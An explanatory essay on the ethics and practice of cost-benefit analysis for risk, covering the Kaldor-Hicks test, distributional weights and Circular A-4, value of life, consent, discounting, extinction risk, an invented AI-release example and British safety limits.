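People who agree on every probability may still disagree about who should bear a risk. Suppose a city could move a fuel depot from a rich district to a poor one at no cost. The districts have equal populations, and the depot would cause one expected death in either place. Households in the rich district earn twice the median income and would together pay up to $20 million to move it. Households in the poor district earn half the median and would accept it for $5 million, because they need the money more.

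By these figures, moving the depot yields a net gain of $15 million, so a cost-benefit analyst would recommend it. But the move shifts the danger from richer people to poorer people without preventing any deaths, and the poorer people may never receive the $5 million.

### The Kaldor-Hicks test

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks supplied the usual justification for such a recommendation. A change passes their test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The rich district could pay the poor one $10 million, which would leave the rich district $10 million better off and the poor one $5 million better off. The move therefore passes, even if the rich district never pays. Under an older and stricter test, named after Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any large public project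 could meet that standard.

Kaldor wanted economists to be able to give advice without comparing one person's happiness with another's, which many of them considered unscientific. His example was Britain's repeal of its tariffs on imported grain, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Kaldor thought economists could say that repeal made it possible to compensate the landowners, and should leave politicians to decide whether to do so.

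One defence of the test is that governments have better ways to help the poor. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke 2023) describes the view that agencies should make the total net gain as large as possible, and Congress can use taxes and benefits to redistribute it. If the city moves the depot and taxes the rich district to pay the poor one, both are better off than if the depot stays where it is. Hicks added another defence in 1941, arguing that a government that applies the test to many decisions will harm different people each time, so almost everyone will probably be better off in the long run.

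Neither defence works for every decision. Tax credits depend on income, so a poor family beside the depot would get no more than an equally poor family across town. Lienke also points out that Congress often leaves agencies to decide who qualifies for health care, housing or food aid, so it makes little sense to tell those agencies to ignore distribution because benefits will correct it.

Losses will not even out if the same people lose each time. If the city uses the same method to place its next incinerator and sewage works, it will keep choosing the poor district because residents there accept less money. And anyone the depot kills can't benefit from later decisions.

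The test also requires analysts to measure a loss by the compensation the losers would accept, but they usually estimate what people would pay to avoid the harm. Suppose the poor district could afford only $5 million to keep the depot out, but would demand $25 million to let it in. The rich district would not pay that much, so the move would fail the test. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* advises agencies to use only willingness to pay. For the depot, that amounts to assuming that the poor district has no right to keep it out.

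### Giving a poor person's dollar more weight

An analyst can also make a dollar count for more when it goes to someone with less. Under the utility function that Weitzman used for climate change, an extra dollar is worth Y^(−e) to a person with income Y, with e in place of η. Dividing this by the value of a dollar to someone with the median income, M, gives the distributional weight:

Weight = Y^(−e) ÷ M^(−e) = (Y ÷ M)^(−e)

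If e is 0, every dollar counts the same. If e is 1.4, a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much at half the median income as it does at the median, and 0.38 times as much at double the median. The rich district's $20 million gain from moving the depot then counts as $7.6 million, and the poor district's $5 million loss counts as $13.2 million, which turns a net gain of $15 million into a net loss of $5.6 million. The weighted gain and loss are equal when e is 1, so the city should move the depot only if e is below 1.

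According to McKenney (2023), in *Updating Circular A-4*, the White House budget office got the figure of 1.4 by averaging the results of nine studies. Viscusi objects that such studies cannot support comparisons between people. Even if a dollar matters less to one person as that person grows richer, it may not matter less to a rich person than to a different, poorer one. This is a fair objection to the evidence, but leaving out the weights doesn't avoid comparing people, because an analyst who counts all dollars equally and recommends the option with the largest total has in effect given everyone a weight of 1. An analyst avoids the comparison only by saying that the winners could compensate the losers and stopping there, without recommending the change.

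A stronger objection is that weights can justify very wasteful rules. In McKenney's example, the median income is $50,000, and one group has an income of $10,000 and another $100,000. Their weights are 9.52 and 0.38, so a rule would pass even if it cost the richer group $24 for every $1 it gave the poorer group. If the government could tax the richer group that $24 and give the money to the poorer group, the poorer group would get far more than $1. Weights are therefore easiest to defend when nobody expects the government to make such a transfer.

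### Circular A-4 and the dispute over weights

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance introduced earlier, calls for agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses from a rule, but they have rarely provided much. McKenney cites a study of 24 major health, safety and environmental rules from 2010 to 2013, none of which came with a full numerical analysis of how gains and losses were distributed. A later study of 15 rules from the first 18 months of the Biden administration found little improvement.

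President Biden ordered a revision in January 2021, and the budget office published a draft in April 2023 and a final version that November. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, found few differences between the two on this subject. Weights were optional, with e normally set at 1.4. Agencies that used them still had to show the ordinary estimate, but could make the weighted one their main result. The final version added that they should not make the weighted estimate the main result if it was less informative about people's welfare.

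Nine peer reviewers commented on the draft. One of them, Blomquist (2025), later collected their views in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* and reported that eight wanted the ordinary estimate to remain the main one. The ninth, Christina Romer, did not say which estimate she preferred, but asked agencies to show costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights.

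The reviewers agreed less about what to do with the weights. Kenneth Gillingham strongly supported allowing them in an additional estimate. William Pizer thought it premature to emphasise them, and Viscusi wanted to delete the section on them. Joseph Cordes worried that a single weighted total would hide whether a rule was efficient, and preferred to leave the weighing to politicians. In the depot case, Romer's breakdown by income would show officials that the poor district loses, which the unweighted gain of $15 million alone would hide, and that the rich district could easily afford to compensate it, which the weighted loss of $5.6 million alone would hide.

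Weighting also carried a legal risk. McKenney warned that opponents of a rule whose benefits exceeded its costs only after weighting could tell a court that it did more harm than good. Agencies had little time to learn whether such challenges would succeed. The new guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) instructed the budget office to revoke the guidance and restore the 2003 text.

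The budget office did so on 12 February. The White House list of the office's memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes no later one on the circular. Agencies are therefore back to describing the distribution of costs and benefits separately, without official weights. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Cordes called the 2003 text still useful but thought a wider analysis, including better evidence on distribution, would have improved it.

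Some economists would exempt certain regulations from cost-benefit analysis. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announced an October 2026 proposal by Greg Leiserson to stop requiring the analysis for rules on taxes, Social Security and other benefits. Leiserson argues that the method's conventions do not make sense for such rules. An ordinary analysis treats a dollar moved from a taxpayer to a pensioner as no net change, although the transfer may be the whole purpose of the rule.

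Britain has kept weights in its official guidance for much longer. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, sets e at 1.3, which gives weights of about 2.5 at half the median income and 0.4 at double. With these weights, the city would still leave the depot where it is. But the Treasury does not use one value of e throughout. For discounting it sets e at 1.0, which would make the two districts' gains and losses exactly equal.

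### Is weighting practical?

Finding out who actually gains and who loses is much harder than applying distributional weights. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many federal agencies could use such weights, and that doing so would help overcome a bias against people with low incomes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines the data and modelling problems that agencies would face in following the 2023 guidance.

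Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, describes how V. Kerry Smith and colleagues estimated the effects of cleaner air in Los Angeles across 103 school districts, allowing for people to move house and for rents to change. Households in the poorest district ended up worse off despite the cleaner air, while those in Beverly Hills gained the most in dollars. An analyst who looked only at pollution would have recorded a gain for the poorest households, and giving that gain extra weight because they are poor would have made the error several times larger.

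Costs are often harder to trace than benefits. Cordes gives the example of a rule that makes firms cut their carbon emissions. The firms pay at first, but may recover the money by raising prices or lowering wages. Agencies have to work out who ultimately pays even if they only want to show gains and losses by income group, as most of the reviewers recommended. This difficulty is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a rule helps the poor, whether or not the analysis uses weights.

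### Combining weights with a value of life

When US agencies value deaths avoided, they normally use one average value of a statistical life for the whole population rather than what each person would pay, so a poor person's death counts as much as a rich person's. Viscusi calculates that this average is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay per death avoided, and 1.4 times what those at the 25th percentile would pay.

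Adding weights to an average value can favour the poor twice. In the depot example, people with the median income might value each death avoided at $10 million. The table compares the results of using the districts' own values and this average, each with and without weights.

| Value per death avoided | Weights | Gain to rich district | Loss to poor district | Net gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
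| $20 million (rich), $5 million (poor) | None | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| $20 million (rich), $5 million (poor) | e = 1.4 | $7.6 million | $13.2 million | −$5.6 million |
| $10 million for everyone | None | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $10 million for everyone | e = 1.4 | $3.8 million | $26.4 million | −$22.6 million |

If the analyst uses one value for everyone and no weights, the depot's location makes no difference to the result. Adding weights to that single value makes a death in the poor district count seven times as much as a death in the rich one, which very few people would defend.

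To avoid this, the budget office assumed in 2023 that the value of a statistical life rises with income exactly as fast as the value of a dollar falls. The rich district would then pay $26.4 million and the poor one $3.8 million, and the weights would turn both amounts back into $10 million. Viscusi replies that the evidence does not support this assumption. The transportation department, for example, assumes that the value of a statistical life rises only in proportion to income, as in the first two rows of the table. The budget office's assumption makes deaths count equally, as most people want, but analysts could reach that result more openly by leaving deaths unweighted and explaining why.

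Whether using an average value helps the poor depends on who pays. Suppose the depot is already in the poor district, and the residents there would have to pay $8 million for a wall that prevents one expected death. At $10 million per death avoided, the wall passes the cost-benefit test. But the residents are willing to pay only $5 million for that protection, so by their own judgement the city would make them $3 million worse off by building it. If the rich district paid for the wall, this objection would not apply.

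### Consent and compensation

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made the more basic objection that a gain to some people does not by itself justify imposing a risk on others. Weights do not answer this objection, because a large enough gain can always exceed the weighted loss. If the rich district would pay $40 million to be rid of the depot, its weighted gain would be $15.2 million and the move would pass again. The people in the poor district would face the same danger and still receive nothing.

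Hansson argues that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them also gets to travel. This does not require everyone's permission, a rule under which a single pedestrian could stop everyone else from driving. The poor district might have to accept the depot if the rich district took the incinerator and both used the fuel, but it would have a good complaint if it got the depot, the incinerator and the sewage works.

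It is hard to decide how much to include in the system. The city could justify almost any risk to the poor district by saying that its residents benefit from modern industry as a whole. But if every risk had to bring a matching benefit by itself, the city could build very little. Hansson's rule is more useful for finding unfair patterns than for judging a single project.

Consent is simpler when each person can refuse. A worker who takes higher pay for a dangerous job has agreed to the exchange, though perhaps reluctantly. The city can't make this kind of bargain with every household near the depot, because a single household could block the project or demand most of the gain. It could instead let the district vote on an offer of payment. The payment would have to reach everyone exposed, and it would have to come in advance, since money paid after an explosion can't compensate the people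 it killed.

Offering money can also change how people see the decision. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, a possible site for nuclear waste. About 51 percent said they would accept the site. When the researchers added an offer of yearly payments, support fell to about 25 percent. Some residents seem to have seen accepting the site as a public duty and the payment as a bribe. The survey covered one unusual hazard, but it suggests that people do not always have the fixed price for accepting a risk that the Kaldor-Hicks test assumes.

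### Do foreigners count?

Economists say people have standing if an analysis counts their gains and losses. Under the 2003 circular, US agencies focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version let agencies use a global total as the main estimate in some cases, but they still had to estimate the effects on US citizens and residents if they could separate these with reasonable accuracy.

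Viscusi argued for keeping domestic benefits first, because many US laws aim to benefit the nation rather than the world. Gillingham replied, in effect, that a purely domestic figure can mislead even someone who cares only about Americans, because it leaves out how other countries respond. Suppose three similar countries can each spend $300 million on a safeguard, and each safeguard is worth $200 million to each of the three countries. No country would act alone, because it would lose $100 million. If all three act, each spends $300 million and receives $600 million in benefits. Viscusi accepted that such cooperation is a domestic benefit, but Blomquist noted that its value depends on uncertain negotiations and on whether other countries keep their promises.

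Cordes proposed counting foreigners to the extent that Americans would pay to protect them, which would probably make a dollar of benefit abroad worth less than a dollar of benefit at home. This fits the usual method, but it makes a foreigner's standing depend on American sympathy. Someone who thinks a death matters because of what the victim loses will want to count it in full wherever it happens.

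Even a global total may not count everyone equally. When the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the worldwide harm from carbon emissions in 2022, it used the US value for deaths in the United States and adjusted that value for income in other countries. If the value rises in proportion to income, a death in a country with a tenth of US income counts a tenth as much. US agencies refuse to make the same adjustment for income differences within the United States.

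### The developer's share of AI risk

A company that develops a frontier AI model gets only part of the model's benefits and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. In an invented example, a developer can release a model now or spend six more months making it safer. Releasing it now would earn the developer an extra $10 billion and bring its customers and others $40 billion in benefits, but would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. The developer can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth.

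| | Developer | World, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Net gain from releasing now | $9 billion | −$50 billion |
| Break-even probability of catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

At any probability between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100, releasing the model now is good for the developer and bad for the world. Competition can widen the gap between the developer's interests and the world's. If $4 billion of the developer's extra profit came from customers it took from a rival, the world would gain nothing from that part, but the developer would have just as much reason to hurry. A developer can also be too cautious. It might hold back a model that would save many patients because the developer would receive little of the benefit and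 could be sued if something went wrong.

A government that counted only its own citizens could make a similar mistake. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If the harm fell equally on people everywhere, a domestic analysis would include only about $4 billion of the $100 billion expected loss. Releasing the model now would pass that analysis if Americans received even a tenth of the $50 billion gain, or $5 billion.

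The release would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test for the world as a whole, since the winners gain $50 billion and would need $100 billion to compensate everyone for the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 4,000, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the release would pass. But the developer could not pay $25 billion in compensation out of its $10 billion, and billions of people who never use the model would bear the risk without having agreed to it. On Hansson's view, the release would be justified only if those people also shared in the benefits, under an arrangement fair enough to make the risk worth taking for them.

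## Can lives, rights and future generations be weighed on one scale?

Distributional weights change how much each person's dollar counts, but every gain and loss still goes into one total. Some critics think that certain things do not belong in a total. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), the Harvard scholar Steven Kelman imagined two friends on an Arctic expedition. One is dying and asks the other to return in ten years and light a candle there. The friend promises, but tells nobody. Ten years later the journey would be a nuisance, and nobody would know if the friend stayed at home. The costs of going exceed the benefits, yet many people think the friend should go.

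An economist could count the satisfaction of keeping the promise as a benefit. Kelman replied that this assumes the answer, because the calculation was supposed to show whether keeping the promise is right. Counting that satisfaction would also give someone who felt no guilt about breaking the promise less reason to keep it.

In another example, police who can't catch a gang of thieves frame an innocent man, and his punishment deters enough crime to outweigh his suffering. Most people would still call this wrong. Kelman did not claim that duties and rights are absolute, since they can conflict. One duty is to make people happier, so costs and benefits still matter. But asthmatics may have a right not to be made ill so that everyone else can be slightly richer, and a net public gain does not cancel that right.

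The magazine that published the article printed several replies in its next issue, under the title *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Three government economists replied that the method is a guide to public decisions, not private ones. That answers the example of the candle but not that of the innocent man, since prosecuting people is a public decision. The economist Robert Solow conceded more, noting that textbooks on the method already accept that some ethical principles can override it.

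The lawyer James DeLong asked what happens when rights conflict. Cleaner air might let one asthmatic stay in a city but eliminate 1,000 jobs, or let 1,000 asthmatics stay but eliminate one job. The right to clean air is the same in both cases, but hardly anyone would think the two choices equivalent. This is a good argument for counting the people affected, but not for converting jobs and asthma into dollars.

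### Goods that people value in different ways

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that human life and the natural environment are not mere commodities, and that an analyst who treats them as such misses their proper place in public life. More broadly, she holds that people value different goods in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites her example of someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. People in that position usually ask what they owe to each person, not which of the two is worth more.

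Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, objects that people sometimes have to compare such goods, and that two things can be comparable without sharing any one property. A council that can fund a clinic or a park, but not both, must choose between them, however differently its members value health and trees.

Two options are incommensurable, in one sense of the word, if neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Some philosophers reply that one career may be better even though the person can't tell, or that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases.

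A single price can make a comparison look more exact than it is. Suppose reasonable people would pay between $20 million and $60 million to keep a wetland. A council should save it if doing so costs $5 million, but not if it costs $200 million. At $40 million the analysis does not settle whether to save it, and an analyst who enters $41 million as "the" value has made the decision for the council. Cass Sunstein, one of the method's best-known defenders, accepted in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) that people do not assess human goods along a single metric.

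### Does a price hide the choice?

Ackerman and Heinzerling's *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) attacked the use of cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy. Two years later they expanded it into a book, which Sunstein reviewed in *Your Money or Your Life* (The New Republic). At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued each death avoided at $6.1 million, based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Ackerman and Heinzerling doubted that workers know the dangers and have other jobs to choose from. They also pointed to studies in which unionised workers received more than twice as much as others for the same risk. The figure also leaves out what people would pay to protect their children and friends.

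Their main objection was moral. They argued that a ban on whaling rests on a shared ethical judgement, and that a survey of what households would pay per whale contains no useful information about that judgement. They also asked whether a company that had spent $6.1 million per statistical life on safety was then free to endanger people.

Kelman also worried that putting a price on something can lower its value. People say that a thing is "not for sale" partly to protect its value, and if they were repeatedly asked what they would take for their vote, they might begin to name a figure. Swiss villagers' support for a nuclear waste site fell when researchers offered them payment, which fits this worry, though the villagers were considering actual money and not a number in an official report.

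Sunstein agreed that using one value for every kind of death is crude and that regulators should pay attention to who bears a risk. But officials still have to decide how strict to be. If cutting the arsenic allowed in drinking water from ten parts per billion to three would cost $900 million a year and prevent at most five deaths, the stricter limit would cost at least $180 million per death avoided, and an official who rejects it has decided that this is too much. Sunstein would prefer the government to state how much it is willing to pay. Cost-benefit analysis does not always favour industry, and studies using it strongly supported removing lead from petrol. In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette recommends the method to environmentalists as a tool.

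Kelman answered this argument too. A regulator who adopts a rule that costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives has "in effect" valued a life at $10 million or more, but may never have thought of that number and may have reached the decision by deliberating about the case. This is true, and it is why the number is worth calculating afterwards. If one agency spends $100 million per death avoided while another turns down a measure that costs $1 million per death avoided, moving $100 million from the first to the second would save 99 more people. As the three economists pointed out in 1981, nobody can find such opportunities without calculating the cost per death avoided.

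In *Incommensurability and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler (1998) separated two questions that both sides had tended to treat as one: whether a net gain makes a project right, and whether officials should use the calculation to choose projects. Adler answered no to the first because, as with the fuel depot, the winners may be willing to pay more only because they are richer.

Officials may still do better with the calculation than without it. They often can't tell directly what would make people's lives go best, they may have aims of their own, and outsiders can check a calculation more easily than a moral intuition. Adler and Eric Posner argued that the method is a reasonable guide to overall welfare when money is about equally useful to winners and losers. Their *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* defends it only in a "suitably constrained" form. On this account, a price can inform a decision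 without settling it, but officials need a way to recognise when they should overrule the result.

### Do people have settled values to measure?

Both cost-benefit analysts and decision analysts assume that people have values that careful questions will reveal. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the sure programme. A second group of 155 was given the same choice in different words. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the sure programme.

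The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and in 2014 reported a clear effect, about half the original size. In the same year David Mandel argued that some people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure programme better than the gamble. When Mandel's version said "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Other psychologists dispute this explanation. If Mandel is right, the students in the original experiment were less inconsistent than they seemed, but an analyst could still get opposite answers from two ordinary descriptions of the same policy.

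Monetary values seem least settled for things that people never buy. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The respondents may have been expressing general concern about birds, and if so, dividing their answers by the number of birds doesn't give a meaningful price per bird.

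The value people put on something also depends on whether they are asked about gaining it or losing it. In 2002 John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that people demanded on average about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The gap was smallest for ordinary goods and largest for things like clean air. Kelman saw this dependence as making the analysis circular, because an analysis meant to decide whether a homeowner should have a right to a view must first assume who has that right in order to know whether to ask about gaining the view or losing it.

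Some decision analysts respond by helping people form a value instead of assuming they already have one. They ask the same question in several ways, point out contradictions and let people reconsider. This probably produces more considered answers, though it also gives the analyst more influence over them. If the answers still disagree, it is more honest to use a range in the analysis than a single value.

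### Should a later life count for less?

At a discount rate of 7 percent, preventing 1,000 cancers in 20 years' time is worth the same as preventing about 260 today. Ackerman and Heinzerling objected that nobody can put a life in a bank to earn interest. Sunstein thought they had a point, but added that almost everyone would rather remove a risk they face now than the same risk 20 years from now. That preference is about their own lives, and it doesn't show how they should treat people who are not yet born.

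Economists discount for two quite different reasons, which they combine in a formula that comes from the work of Frank Ramsey in the 1920s:

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The term ηg reduces the weight of a future dollar because its owner will probably be better off. The term ρ reduces the weight of future welfare only because it is in the future, a practice Ramsey called "ethically indefensible".

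Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government set ρ at 0.1 percent to allow for the chance of human extinction. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, the discount rate was 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus preferred values close to 1.5 percent for ρ, 2 for η and 2 percent for growth, which give a rate of 5.5 percent. About a third of the difference comes from ρ. The rest comes from assumptions about how rich future people will be and how much that matters. Two economists can therefore care equally about future welfare and still recommend very different climate policies.

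The distinction also partly answers the complaint about lives. If people in 2080 are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for us, but dying will be at least as bad. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book therefore discounts money at 3.5 percent and risks to health and life at 1.5 percent, a rate that leaves out the part reflecting growing wealth.

One argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money is that analysts would otherwise always recommend waiting to save people. Suppose saving a life always costs $10 million, and money earns 3 percent a year. A $10 million fund could save one person now, two after 24 years, and four after 48, so waiting would always save more people. But the reason to wait in this example is that the money grows, which doesn't show that a death matters less because it happens later. In practice, the cheapest chances to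 save people may also disappear while the fund grows.

Kenneth Arrow made a stronger objection to setting ρ at zero. If very many future generations each count as much as the present one, people alive today might have to save most of their income for them. Arrow thought morality does not demand this and allows people to give some preference to themselves and those close to them. Economists remain divided. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting and reported in 2018 that the most common value for ρ was zero, the median 0.5 percent and the average 1.1 percent.

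### Is extinction worse than everyone's death?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might then last for an immense time.

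Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in 2019, using a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people. Only about 23 percent of participants thought the step from that catastrophe to extinction was larger than the step from no catastrophe to that one. When the question added that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future, 77 percent did. Unlike in the disease problem, the second version contained new information. The result suggests that many people had not been thinking about the future at all, and that an analyst surveying them would have to decide whether to mention it.

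One side of the philosophical dispute holds that extinction is bad only for those who die or lose what they care about, because a child who is never conceived doesn't exist to miss anything. Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973 as being in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people.

The economist and philosopher John Broome showed that this neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If "neutral" means "equally good", then each life is exactly as good as no child, so the two lives must be as good as each other, which contradicts the assumption that one is better. A defender can avoid the contradiction by saying that having the child and not having it are incommensurable, like Raz's two careers. But the analyst can then no longer enter the missing lives as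 zero, because they have no numerical value.

If the analyst instead adds up the welfare of everyone who might live, the lives lost to extinction count in full. But Parfit saw that this view also has an unwelcome implication, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the "repugnant conclusion" and spent decades looking for a theory that avoided it.

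Suppose the population would stay at 8 billion, everyone now alive would live another 40 years, and humanity would last a million years if it did not go extinct today. Suppose also that each year of life is worth $250,000, so 40 years are worth $10 million. The table gives the value of removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction today.

| Discount rate on welfare (ρ) | Counting only people now alive | Counting future people too |
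|---|---|---|
| 3% | $47 billion | $67 billion |
| 1% | $66 billion | $200 billion |
| 0.1% | $78 billion | $2 trillion |
| 0 | $80 billion | $2 quadrillion |

At a 3 percent discount rate, counting future people raises the value by less than half. With no discounting, counting them multiplies it by 25,000, to more than the world produces in 15 years, and tiny probabilities begin to outweigh everything else. A $100 billion programme would fail a cost-benefit test in every row if only people now alive count, but pass in all but the top row if future people count too.

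The figure of $2 quadrillion also depends on humanity lasting a million years if it survives this one danger. If other dangers pose a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, the expected future is about 1,000 years, and the value falls to $2 trillion even without discounting future welfare.

### Putting limits around the calculation

Many legal systems use cost-benefit analysis for some decisions and restrict it in others. In 1981, the US Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust in textile mills, ruling that the workplace safety law required the most protective feasible standard, whether or not the benefits exceeded the costs. The law professor Gregory Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, defends such rules as expressing duties to individuals, whose separate claims are ignored when an analyst looks only for the largest total. But feasibility depends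 on what an industry can afford, so workers in a profitable industry may get more protection than workers who face the same danger in a struggling one.

British law puts the calculation between two limits, in nuclear power and other industries. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, set out these limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Zone | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
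|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low, usually without detailed analysis |

The rule for the middle zone comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliament used the words "reasonably practicable" in the general safety law of 1974, which also requires an accused employer to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

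Neither the courts nor the regulator has set a number for gross disproportion. At an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the regulator suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two when the risk is low, rising to ten when it is high.

The regulator's guidance gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At £1,336,800 per death and smaller sums for the injuries, eliminating that risk for the 25 years is worth about £9,300. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than that. If the benefit is multiplied by a factor of ten, the company may have to spend about £93,000.

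The upper limit gives each person some of the protection Kelman wanted, because a large gain to other people does not normally justify exceeding it. Within the middle zone, the factor favours people exposed to the danger over those who profit from it. An economist could object that a company spending ten times the usual value to prevent one death might have prevented ten deaths elsewhere for the same money. This objection would be serious if the company would otherwise spend the money on safety elsewhere, but the company would more likely keep the money.

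Limits on individual risk do not work well for very large accidents. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth would only just reach the lower limit for each person's risk, although the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. The regulator therefore added a separate test for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000.

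## Can outsiders check the analysis, and how accurate has it been?

The company that runs a chemical plant usually judges for itself whether another safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it saves money if the answer is yes. Government departments have a similar conflict of interest when they analyse a rule that their minister has already announced. Outsiders therefore need a way to check these analyses.

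A reviewer checking the highway agency's choice of a concrete wall would want the list of options, including any the agency dropped early. The reviewer would also need a source for each number, such as the crash records behind the forecast of one death a year, and a copy of the spreadsheet to rerun with other figures, including a discount rate other than the 3 percent the agency assumed.

An analysis should keep facts separate from value judgments. Engineers can give evidence that a concrete barrier prevents 80 percent of deaths, but officials have to answer for valuing each death avoided at $14.2 million. A record of changes to the analysis is also useful. If the first draft had forecast 0.6 deaths a year, neither barrier would have been worth its cost, and a reviewer would want to know who raised the forecast to 1 and why.

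Since 1993, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required US agencies to publish the changes they make to a rule during White House review. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) complained that agencies often ignore the official instructions for the analysis, and that some analyses of major rules contain no figures for benefits at all. Analyses that do include such figures are usually so dense that even experienced readers struggle to follow them. Robinson proposed a central collection of finished analyses, so that outsiders could find them and analysts could build on earlier work.

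### Testing the inputs

In a one-way sensitivity test, the analyst changes one input at a time and keeps the rest fixed. The table shows such a test for the highway agency, using invented ranges.

| Input | Low value | Best option | High value | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year without a barrier | 0.5 | Leave the road alone | 1.5 | Concrete |
| Share of deaths that concrete prevents | 65% | Cable | 90% | Concrete |
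| Cost of building the concrete wall | $95 million | Concrete | $135 million | Cable |
| Yearly upkeep of the cable | $0.3 million | Concrete | $1.2 million | Concrete |

Cable upkeep does not affect the choice, so a reviewer can ignore it and focus on the other three inputs.

The analyst can also solve for the break-even value, where two options are equal. Concrete and cable are equally good if concrete prevents 72 percent of deaths. Reviewers who doubt the agency's figure of 80 percent then only have to decide whether the true figure is above or below 72 percent.

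One-way tests can miss problems that arise when several inputs are wrong together. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, according to how likely each value is, and calculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the number of deaths a year is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the success rate for concrete is equally likely to be anything from 65 to 90 percent. Concrete is then the best option in about 63 percent of runs, cable in 22 percent and leaving the road alone in 15 percent. The wall is worth $48 million on average, but it has a 21 percent chance of costing more than it is worth.

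These percentages depend on the ranges the analyst enters. If the agency had used a range of 0.8 to 1.2 deaths a year, the chance of a loss would have fallen from 21 percent to less than 1 percent, with no new evidence about the road. The simulation also assumed that the two inputs vary independently. A reviewer should therefore ask where the ranges came from and whether one mistake could affect several inputs at once.

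### Who reviews official analyses?

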